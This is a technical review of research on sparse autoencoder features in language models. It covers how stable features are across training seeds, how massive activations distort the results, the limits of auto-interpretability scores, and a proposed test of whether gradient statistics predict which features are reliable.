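A gradient statistic could predict stability, faithfulness and interpretability only if the same features tended to have all three. The largest study of individual features found that the three mostly occurred together. Later work found exceptions, including some of the features researchers are most likely to choose to study.

### What stable features contribute

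Gerasimov and colleagues trained their 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each and 64 active per token. The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75, but relatively few features had probabilities near the middle of the range. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

To compare how much the two groups matter, they set either N random stable features or 4N unstable ones to zero. They used more unstable features because those fire less often, with an average frequency of 0.0018 compared with 0.0044 for stable features. At these rates, the 4N unstable features fire about 1.6 times as often in total as the N stable ones. Removing the unstable features still lowered explained variance only slightly and made GPT-2's next-token predictions only modestly worse. Removing the stable features did far more damage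 on both measures.

This comparison controls for how often features fire but not for how strongly they fire, and stable features also had more very large activations. Removing a contribution twice as large adds roughly four times as much squared error, so activation strength may explain part of the difference.

Stable features also had better descriptions. They were 4.5 times as likely as unstable features to have a perfect auto-interpretability score. That ratio makes the difference in quality look larger than it is, because a perfect score requires 14 correct answers out of 14. For example, if descriptions led to the right answer 95% of the time for stable features and 85% of the time for unstable ones, 49% of stable features and 10% of unstable ones would have perfect scores, a ratio of 4.7.

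The descriptions also differed in content. Unstable features typically responded to spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones responded to reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". The table shows how often two words that reflect this difference appeared in descriptions that scored above 0.7.

| Reappearance probability | Descriptions | Contain "substring" | Contain "phrase" |
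|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 1,020 | 38.9% | 4.1% |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 220 | 20.9% | 20.5% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 1,053 | 12.1% | 31.3% |
| 0.95 to 1 | 6,547 | 11.3% | 32.0% |

More than half of the change happens between the first two rows, so the features that almost never reappear seem to be a distinct group. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone, although the test set had only 100 descriptions.

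### Unstable features in a shared subspace

An unstable feature may be an accident of one run, or it may be one of several ways to describe something real. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for signs of the second possibility in the decoder columns. They first measured effective rank, the number of dimensions that a set of vectors mainly uses. If pₖ is the k-th singular value of the matrix of columns divided by the sum of all its singular values, then

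effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, and values of 3 and 1 give 1.75. In samples of equal size, unstable features had an effective rank of 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with 80–81% for stable features. Unstable features therefore occupy a smaller part of the space, but 450 to 500 dimensions is still a lot.

Next, they took the r directions that best capture one SAE's unstable columns and tested them on another SAE. The directions captured the second SAE's unstable columns almost as well as the first's. This result is most informative when r is small, because a random direction already has about 65% of its squared length in any given 500-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's activation space. A simple classifier gave similar evidence, since training it to recognise unstable columns in one SAE made it work about equally well on another,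 with an F1 of around 0.7.

They also built artificial data in which a shared subspace causes instability. The data had 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly, but the features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25.

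Rotation within the plane cannot fully explain this result. Four columns evenly spaced around a plane would leave every direction in it within 45 degrees of a column, which is close enough to match at the usual threshold. The learned columns must therefore have been unevenly spaced or pointed partly out of the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues present the shared subspace as one mechanism that can produce unstable features, not the only one.

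Another test on this artificial data is relevant to gradients. The researchers selected data points with exactly one active unstable feature and added that feature's dictionary column to the residual. The resulting vectors clustered around the true features in the plane. Replacing the columns with the cluster centres brought the dictionary closer to the true features, but the method requires knowing the number of true features.

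The decoder gradient is proportional to the same residual. If a learned feature fires for several true features, its gradients should therefore point in several directions, whereas one whose decoder column matches a single true feature leaves almost no residual. Both have a GSNR of zero at convergence, but the first would have a higher gradient variance, so the variance alone might reveal some unstable features that GSNR misses. In a real SAE, however, the residual also contains the errors of every other feature.

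### Single features and whole dictionaries

Stable features can also form a good dictionary by themselves. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and trained the resulting dictionary on about 2 million tokens. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. A dictionary of the least reproducible features did worse than a randomly initialized one trained for equally long.

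The pooled dictionary scored 0.850 on auto-interpretability, compared with 0.818 for a standard SAE. That difference is twice the minimum Chanin considers reliable, while the changes in three other benchmark scores were probably noise. Some pooled features became less reproducible during the brief training, which suggests unstable directions help reconstruction a little.

Comparing types of SAE gives a different result. All results in the table use the same layer and dictionary size. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several levels of sparsity.

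| SAE | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Among the TopK SAEs, those with more active features reconstructed better but were less stable. If the gradient noise scale tracked explained variance across these runs, it would rank them in the wrong order for stability. The trade-off is not inevitable, since JumpReLU reconstructed as well as the last TopK SAE and had more stable features. A statistic could rank features correctly within one dictionary but fail to rank dictionaries against each other, or vice versa.

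### Important features that do not reappear

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on ten language models and ranked the features by importance, measured by how much the next-token loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Four other models showed the same pattern just as strongly.

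The cause is massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions on a few tokens. They attract the model's attention to those tokens. They are so large that in the middle layers a single direction, the first principal component, accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance.

An SAE can reconstruct this direction in many ways. For example, if the direction is the first of three axes and a token has activation vector (12, 0, 0), a single column (1, 0, 0) with an activation of 12 reconstructs the vector exactly. The columns (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) also reconstruct it with activations of 10 each, because their second components cancel. Another run might instead learn (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). Every cosine between the two pairs is 0.36, so no feature in one pair matches a feature in the other.

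Each feature in such a pair also seems very important, because removing it exposes the other's error. Removing the first one leaves (6, −8, 0), which has a large sideways error that the first had cancelled. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of the top features, and this caused 88–100% of the damage that removing the whole features did.

Each model had between 38 and 106 of these partly aligned features, called tiles, which made up about 1% of its live features. At most 2.6% of the tiles reappeared in another run. Features with little alignment to the main direction reappeared at the normal rate, and the rare features almost parallel to it reappeared every time.

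An L1 penalty discourages tiles because the pair in the example needs a total activation of 20, while the single column needs only 12. Adding a small L1 penalty to the TopK SAEs on GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 features with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Most of the top features were still partly aligned with the main direction, but different runs mostly agreed on them.

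A more direct remedy is to remove the first principal component before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that had a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Leaving the aligned features out of the ranking worked about as well (77.5–96%) and required no retraining. But across the whole dictionary, only 44–68% of features had a match after the component was removed, so massive activations do not explain most of the instability.

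Massive activations also inflate explained variance. Suppose the main direction holds a share w of the total variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly. The unexplained share of the remaining variance is then about 1/(1 − w) times the reported unexplained share. SAEs on Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction.

These findings seem to contradict those of Gerasimov and colleagues, who also trained TopK SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2, but the reversal affects only the top of the ranking. Over all features, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive rank correlation in every model (0.11 to 0.19). The data probably differed as well. Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs explained 99.6% of the total variance and about 86% of the variance outside the main direction. Gerasimov and colleagues report 89%, which is much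 closer to the second figure and suggests that their activations contained few of the outliers or that their preprocessing reduced them.

The result also depends on how a researcher removes a feature. Delisle and Tan repeated the ranking by replacing each activation with another nonzero value of the same feature. In GPT-2, 83% of the top 50 features then had a match even with the main direction present. In Pythia 1.4B the share was only 27.5%, so the reversal remained. The two Gemma models, in which the main direction is less dominant, had not shown the reversal in the original ranking.

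### How massive activations could distort gradients

Delisle and Tan did not measure gradients, but the same tokens would probably dominate them, because the decoder gradient is −2zᵢ(x − x̂). Suppose that one token in 100 has activations 100 times as large as the others. Early in training, when the SAE reconstructs very little, both zᵢ and the residual x − x̂ are about 100 times as large on that token, so its gradient is about 10,000 times as large. If all the gradients point the same way, these rare tokens supply 99% of the mean gradient. The noise scale is then about 97 and depends almost entirely on how rare the outliers are.

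The activations on outlier tokens also resemble one another, so their gradients should agree. These gradients would consistently move every partly aligned column towards the main direction, giving it a high GSNR on those tokens. Once the columns jointly reconstruct that direction, the gradients disappear and the columns stay roughly where they are. The features with the most consistent early gradients could then be tiles, which almost never reappear. The two dictionaries that fit the same plane perfectly had the same problem.

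The distortion is probably smaller late in training, because errors along the main direction made up less than 0.3% of the total error in the trained SAEs. But tiles still have large activations on the outlier tokens, and these multiply any remaining residual. A test of gradient statistics should therefore remove the first principal component from the activations, or at least report results with and without the aligned features.

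### Plausible descriptions of random networks

Auto-interpretability is also an unreliable substitute for stability. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomized weights. The auto-interpretability scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped in the largest model, but the randomized versions scored lower in the smallest. Scores fell to about chance only when the researchers replaced each token's embedding, its input vector, with new random noise every time the token occurred.

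A random network still preserves much of the structure of its input. If an input vector is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sparse sum of the transformed directions, which an SAE can find. The features of random networks fired mostly on one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, but the auto-interpretability score did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score does not show that SAEs learn more from trained networks than from random ones, though they do not rule out that SAEs do.

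One commenter in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* attributed the similar scores to single-token features, which are the easiest to describe. The commenter also pointed out that Bricken and colleagues had already trained an SAE on a random one-layer model in 2023. They found many single-token features but could make little sense of the others. This explanation implies a problem with the score rather than with SAEs, and Heap and colleagues reach a similar conclusion.

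The experiment on a random GPT-2 by Gerasimov and colleagues is a more useful reply, because cross-seed stability did detect the difference there across a wide range of matching thresholds.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) extended the criticism by randomizing parts of the SAE instead of the language model. In one version, each decoder column had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On Gemma 2 2B, this version scored 0.88 for auto-interpretability, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. Another version froze the decoder. At one sparsity level, its best single feature for each concept detected it with 70% accuracy on average, the same as in an ordinary SAE.

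Korznikov and colleagues did not compare seeds, but frozen decoders drawn with different seeds should have almost no features in common. With 73,728 columns drawn uniformly at random in 2,304 dimensions, a column's best match in a second dictionary would typically have a cosine of only about 0.1. A dictionary can therefore do well on a standard test of concept detection without any stability across seeds.

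Other tests separate trained dictionaries from random ones more clearly. *SAE-Audit* (2026) compares an SAE with a random dictionary of the same size on text about clinical trials. The SAE's features detected 58 attributes of the trials, against 19 for the random dictionary, and 46% of the SAE's features passed a standard interpretability test, against 20% of the random ones. The gap may be wider here because this baseline was entirely untrained, whereas Korznikov and colleagues froze some parts of theirs and trained the rest.

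*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) likewise reports that scores based on matching features to human-labelled concepts in images distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones. The untrained SAE scored higher on another metric in the same comparison.

### Real features that fail a stability test

A researcher who discards unstable features may lose interpretable ones. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) studied an SAE with 2,048 features on Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. To test each feature's interpretability, a language model had to pick out the one protein segment of five on which the feature did not fire. Of 141 features that fire fairly rarely, 12% passed. Among the 17 of these with an average matched cosine of at least 0.5 in two other seeds, 53% passed,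 so keeping only those 17 would have discarded about half of the features that passed.

Much of this relationship came from differences between kinds of concept. Features for particular amino acids were both stable and easy to recognise, while features for biological functions were neither. In a separate comparison of the best feature for each known concept, stability correlated at 0.51 with how well the feature detected its concept, but the correlation fell to between 0.09 and 0.19 within a single kind of concept.

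A simpler measure that needs only one SAE ranked the 141 features better than stability did. For each feature, Jedryszek and Crook computed the share of its firings that fell on its most common amino acid. This share scored 0.77 on a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1, while stability scored 0.40. But the judge relied heavily on amino-acid identity, and a mechanical rule that used only amino-acid identity was slightly more accurate than the judge. The researchers also thought of the measure after seeing these same results.

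The stability filter would have discarded five features whose meanings were well supported by independent biological annotations. Their stability scores were between 0.21 and 0.41. Four responded to sites where proteins bind zinc. The fifth responded to a short sequence called the HRD motif, firing on nine of the 23 known HRD motifs in the data, 114 times the rate expected for that amino acid.

These five features also did not seem to belong to a subspace that other seeds recovered. Their subspace stability averaged 0.13, compared with 0.36 for amino-acid features. The sample is very small, and matching an annotation does not prove that Boltz-1 uses a feature. Still, rarely reappearing across seeds is weak evidence that a feature is meaningless.

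### Choosing a target for a gradient statistic

Researchers should first test whether a gradient statistic predicts a feature's reappearance probability, because that probability separated the trained GPT-2 from the random one. They should measure the effect of removing each feature separately, since the features that do the most damage when removed can be tiles. For features that do not reappear, they could also check whether other seeds recover the same subspace.

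A correlation with auto-interpretability would be much weaker evidence. A feature that fires on a single token is easy to describe. If that token has a similar activation vector each time, the feature's gradients should also be consistent, even in a network with random weights. The GSNR could therefore predict which features are easy to describe even if those features reflect nothing the language model learned.

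The auto-interpretability score is also hard to validate. Chanin could test several other SAE benchmarks on artificial data with known features, but not this one, because it requires real text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in these scores to choices such as the text, examples and explaining model.

Random networks provide a useful control for either target. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title refers to a brain scan that seemed to show activity in a dead fish, proposes repeating an analysis on B randomized networks and computing

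p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Here the score could be the correlation between GSNR and auto-interpretability within one SAE. If the correlation is just as high in random networks, it is not evidence about what the model learned in training. Even if the trained network scores higher than every random one, p can't reach 0.05 with fewer than 19 random networks. Each random network needs its own SAE, or several trained with different seeds if the target is reappearance probability.

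## Predicting stability from one training run

In November 2026, Lim and colleagues predicted the stability of an SAE's features from six simple statistics of a single run. A gradient statistic is worth logging only if it improves on their predictions.

They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on one layer of Pythia 70M, using three seeds at each of three sparsity levels (64, 128 and 256 active features per token) and up to 1 billion tokens per run. They compared stable features, which had a match in both other seeds, with unstable ones, which had a match in neither. They left out features that had a match in only one other seed and features that rarely fired. These exclusions make stability easier to predict, because the omitted features include many that reappear about half the time. When they repeated the experiment on Pythia 160M, 9,855 of the 12,288 features remained after the exclusions.

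### The six statistics

For each feature, Lim and colleagues computed six statistics on 1.31 million held-out tokens and combined them into one score with logistic regression. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random stable feature scores higher than a random unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5, and all six statistics together reached 0.869. The table shows the AUROC of each statistic alone and how much the combined AUROC fell without it, for SAEs with 64 active features after 1 billion tokens.

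| Statistic | Meaning | Alone | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | Mean cosine similarity between a feature's decoder column and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Reconstruction contribution | Mean rise in squared error from zeroing the feature on tokens where it fires | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Mean activation | Average activation when the feature fires | 0.780 | 0.037 |
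| Encoder norm | Length of the feature's encoder weights | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Firing frequency | Share of tokens on which the feature fires | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | Offset the encoder adds before choosing the active features | 0.545 | 0.004 |

Adding firing frequency to the classifier's other five inputs does not improve its predictions. The raw GSNR is roughly proportional to firing frequency, so the part of it that reflects firing frequency would not improve them either.

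None of the six is a gradient statistic, but reconstruction contribution contains part of a gradient. Setting feature i to zero changes the residual from e to e + zᵢdᵢ. Since the column has length one, the squared error rises by

zᵢ² + 2zᵢ(dᵢ · e) = zᵢ² − gᵢ · dᵢ

where gᵢ is the decoder gradient. The last term is the gradient's component along the column. The GSNR of a decoder column uses only the component at right angles to it, which none of the six statistics measures, so it could still contain new information.

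A cutoff that keeps 90% of the stable features would raise the stable share of the labelled features only from about 76% to about 88%. At an AUROC of 0.869, it would also keep about 38% of the unstable features. Both estimates assume that the scores of stable and unstable features follow two bell curves of equal width.

### Ruling out a geometric accident

Lim and colleagues first shuffled the stability labels 1,000 times and refitted the classifier. The average AUROC was 0.50 at each sparsity level, so the procedure does not produce high scores by itself.

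Neighbour crowding and the stability labels both come from angles between decoder columns, so a feature in a dense part of the space might find a match simply because many columns are nearby. To test this, Lim and colleagues randomly rotated the other seed's dictionary, which keeps the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the first dictionary. No pair then reached the 0.7 threshold, so they labelled the best-matched features as stable, keeping the same stable share as before. Crowding predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.501, which is about chance.

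Rotation also moves the other dictionary's dense regions away from the first's. If both seeds have a dense region in the same place, a crowded feature could still match the wrong neighbour there. To test this, Lim and colleagues correlated the activations of matched features across tokens. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second-best. Agreement was highest among the most crowded tenth of features, at 0.95, compared with 0.87 among the most isolated tenth. When they also required a correlation of at least 0.5 with the match in both other seeds, the six statistics still reached 0.872.

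Crowding predicted stability about equally well among rare and common features. Its predictions were more accurate when the labels were more reliable. In a separate set of runs with 500 million tokens, its AUROC rose from 0.812 to 0.857 when Lim and colleagues used five seeds instead of three.

### Why crowded features reappear

Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every seed would have to find an isolated direction, while columns in a crowded region could rotate freely. They suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts that always need many features, while isolated features may arise by chance from the starting weights. Another possibility is that different seeds find the same subspace and place some column close enough to count as a match. The activation correlations make this less likely, because the matched features fire on the same tokens.

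Crowding may also reflect how much training has changed a feature. Among 8,192 random columns in 512 dimensions, a column's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours is about 0.15. If training gathers columns around related concepts, a column that has barely left its random start will have few close neighbours and will also differ between seeds, which would fit the learning-speed account. Giving the classifier the distance each column has moved since the start of training as an additional input would test this explanation.

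### Where the prediction fails

With 256 active features per token, only 3.4% of features were stable after 1 billion tokens, and the AUROC fell to 0.708. About 69% of the features never fired, but only about 16% of those that did were stable. Adjusting the matching threshold to the similarities expected by chance raised the share of matches to at most 15%. The classifier is therefore least accurate in dictionaries with few stable features, where researchers most need help finding them.

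Prediction also transferred poorly from early to late training. A classifier fitted after 50 million tokens scored 0.937 at that point but only 0.697 after 1 billion. Between these checkpoints, the share of labelled features that were stable rose from 15% to 76%. Lim and colleagues gave the classifier statistics from the late checkpoint for the later test, so the result does not show whether early statistics could predict which features will eventually be stable.

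How well the classifier transferred between models depended on how the statistics were scaled. Before fitting it, Lim and colleagues subtracted each statistic's mean and divided by its standard deviation. The table shows the results of applying the Pythia 70M classifier to other models, using either Pythia 70M's means and standard deviations or the new model's own.

| New model | Original scaling | New scaling | Classifier fitted on the new model |
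|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.848 | 0.846 | 0.852 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.816 | 0.819 | 0.831 |
| GPT-2 | 0.414 | 0.772 | 0.823 |

With the original scaling, predictions on GPT-2 were worse than guessing. Reconstruction contribution varied 142 times as much on GPT-2 as on Pythia 70M, so it overwhelmed the other statistics. Refitting the scaling requires no stability labels, but it doesn't always help. In the transfer from early to late training, it lowered the AUROC from 0.697 to 0.630.

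Raw gradient statistics would carry the same risk. If one model's activations are ten times as large as another's, the SAE's gradients are about 100 times as large and their variance is about 10,000 times as large. The GSNR is a ratio, so this scale factor cancels, but unusual tokens can still make GSNRs incomparable between models. Lim and colleagues used 128-token sequences and kept the first token of each, whose activation vector was 9 times the typical length in Pythia 70M and 34 times in GPT-2. Early in training, if a feature fired at every position with all its gradients in the same direction, first tokens would supply about 39% of its mean gradient in Pythia and 90% in GPT-2.

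### The search for direct evidence

A search in early December 2026 found no published study that computes the GSNR, the noise scale or the optimizer's moments for each feature of an SAE and compares them with stability, fidelity or interpretability.

The closest work is *Variational Sparse Coding with Learned Thresholding* (Fallah and Rozell, 2022). Fallah and Rozell trained a dictionary of 256 elements on small patches of natural images. Their encoder output a probability distribution, and training drew random activations from it. In one version, each activation was either zero or drawn from a continuous distribution. With one draw per step, the gradients in this version had a low signal-to-noise ratio, and the dictionary lacked clear wavelets, the localized striped patterns that sparse coding usually finds in images. With 20 draws, the ratio rose and wavelets appeared. Fallah and Rozell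 "speculate" that the noisy gradients explain the missing wavelets.

This is weak evidence for predicting which features to trust. The ratio was averaged over the whole dictionary, so it cannot distinguish one feature from another, and the experiment did not compare features across seeds. The noise came from redrawing the activations for the same patch, not from differences between training examples. The number of draws could also have affected both outcomes separately, because training with 20 draws keeps only the draw with the best objective.

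*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) logs the length of the gradient for a purpose other than predicting stability. It does this for the whole SAE, the encoder and the decoder, but not for single features. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) lists the measures that earlier researchers used to evaluate SAEs. The list includes similarity across seeds and automatic interpretability scores, but no gradient statistic.

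*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire, shows that Adam's running averages matter for rare inputs. On Gemma 2 2B, storing these averages in 8 bits instead of 32 made the reconstruction error 23 times as high on unusually large activations that training had excluded, but barely changed accuracy at detecting concepts. The experiment did not use the averages to predict anything about individual features.

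Outside SAEs, *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to find which parts of a language model perform a task. It computes gradients with respect to the model's own weights on paraphrased prompts, then scores each attention head or feed-forward matrix by how well the gradients agree across examples and by the component's share of the main gradient directions in its layer. On GPT-2, the ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the known circuit for working out who receives an object in a sentence. However, all the heads in a layer have the same agreement score, so only the share distinguishes between them. Features within one SAE are more like heads within one layer, so this result does not show that gradient agreement could rank those features.

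### Labels for a decisive test

A direct test is feasible on a small language model. It could use 40 SAEs, less than half the number that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, with a billion training tokens each. The researcher would fit the classifier on 20 of them and test it on the other 20, matching features only within each group to keep the two sets of labels separate. With only three seeds, the labels can't be separated this way, because seed A's labels come from B and C, and seed B's come from A and C.

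Each feature could reappear in any of 19 other SAEs, so the standard error of its estimated reappearance probability would be at most about 0.11. The test could then include features with intermediate reappearance probabilities, for example by checking how well each predictor ranks all the features by that probability.

The results should also hold at several matching thresholds. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, trained small dictionaries on artificial data with known features. Their threshold depends on how similar the true features are, and would be 0.87 if these were all perpendicular. Of the features, 55% were recovered with some of the three seeds but not others, although the average best cosine changed by at most 0.0054. Many features must have been close to the threshold. Reporting the average best cosine as well as the yes-or-no label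 would show whether a result depends on these borderline features.

The source of randomness matters too. Most studies of stability changed only the starting weights between seeds, but Brzozowski and Chung point out that Fel and colleagues changed the order of the data instead. A third group of 20 SAEs could share their starting weights but receive the data in different orders. The GSNR reflects differences between examples, so it might predict which features reappear when the data order changes, even if it can't predict which reappear when the starting weights change.

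### What to log and when

The training code should log gradients over fixed windows of, say, 100 batches, at token counts the researcher chooses before seeing any stability labels. With 32,768 tokens per batch, a window covers 3.3 million tokens, so a feature at Lim and colleagues' minimum firing rate would fire about 250 times per window.

For each feature, the code needs the number of firings n, the sum of its tangent gradients and the sum of their squared lengths. Let S be the squared length of the mean gradient and Q the mean squared length, both over tokens where the feature fires. Then

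V = n(Q − S) / (n − 1)

firing-conditional GSNR = (S − V/n) / V

These formulas correct for the biases that sampling noise causes. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) also describes these biases for averages over batches. The same sums give the raw GSNR when inactive tokens are included as zeros.

The researcher could also record V by itself, because noise may reveal features that respond to several concepts even after their mean gradient has vanished. If the test includes Adam's running averages, the code should store them in at least 16 bits. In the quantization experiment, 8-bit storage made one parameter's updates about 13 times smaller than they should have been.

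### What would count as an improvement

The main result would be

gain = AUROC(six statistics + gradient statistics) − AUROC(six statistics)

A reasonable minimum difference in AUROC is 0.01, because removing any one of the four weakest predictors from Lim and colleagues' classifier lowers its AUROC by less than that. A difference of 0.01 is also large enough to measure. With about 5,000 stable and 1,700 unstable features in one SAE, an AUROC near 0.87 has a standard error of about 0.004, if we treat the features as independent. Comparing two classifiers on the same features should usually be even more precise.

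The baseline should include the distance each column has moved and the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder vectors, since both are easy to compute and might predict stability. It should also allow curved relationships and interactions. Otherwise, the GSNR could seem useful only because it combines firing frequency and activation strength in a way that a weighted sum cannot.

As a further control, the researcher would group features with similar firing frequency, activation strength and crowding, then shuffle the GSNR values within each group. If the gain remains after shuffling, it comes from these statistics and not from the gradients.

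The classifier should then be tested on models and hyperparameters not used to fit it. These could include GPT-2, other SAE designs, and different learning rates, batch sizes and sparsity levels, changed one at a time. Converting every statistic to a percentile within its own dictionary would put all models on the same scale and prevent a repeat of the GPT-2 failure, where a statistic varied 142 times as much in one model as in another. The tests should also include 256 active features per token, where the current classifier does worst, to show whether gradients help there.

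The most useful result would be an early forecast that uses gradients from the first 50 million tokens to predict stability at one billion. The baseline should be the six statistics from the same early checkpoint. Gradients should help most here if they indicate how a column will change, while the other statistics describe only its current state.

### Separate tests for fidelity and interpretability

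Better predictions of stability would not necessarily mean better predictions of the other two targets. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) found that, in a related kind of network, Adam reached almost 50% lower loss than plain gradient descent at the highest learning rate tested, but the features were about equally useful for classification. A gradient statistic could likewise track progress on the loss without tracking feature quality.

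To test fidelity, the researcher would set each feature to zero and check whether the GSNR predicts the resulting damage better than mean activation does. Results should be reported separately for ordinary tokens and tokens with unusually large activations, because average scores hid the damage to the latter in the quantization experiment.

Scoring interpretability requires more test passages per feature than usual. Paulo and Belrose scored each description on 100 passages where the feature fired and 100 where it didn't. If a description is right 85% of the time, the standard error is about 0.025 with 200 passages and 0.095 with the 14 that Gerasimov and colleagues used. The control would again be SAEs trained on a language model with random weights.

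### Results that would favour each view

Finding no gain would mean little if the measurement could not detect a real one. The researcher should first run the whole procedure on artificial data in which some features are unstable because training ends too early and others because several dictionaries fit equally well. The GSNR should help with the first group but not necessarily the second. If it helps with the first, the results on language models would bear on the competing views as follows.

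| Result on language models | View it would favour |
|---|---|
| Firing-conditional GSNR gives a gain of at least 0.01 on new seeds, models and hyperparameters, even among features that fire equally often | Consistent gradients mark reproducible features |
| The gain is large in short runs and disappears in runs long enough for stability to level off | Unstable features are mostly unfinished |
| Raw GSNR predicts stability alone but adds nothing to the six statistics | Gradient signal mostly measures how often a feature fires |
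| GSNR predicts which features survive a new data order but not new starting weights | The starting weights decide between equally good dictionaries |

The answer could differ between groups of features, such as rare features and those partly aligned with a massive activation direction. An average gain over the whole dictionary would hide that difference, so the researcher should also report the gain for each group.
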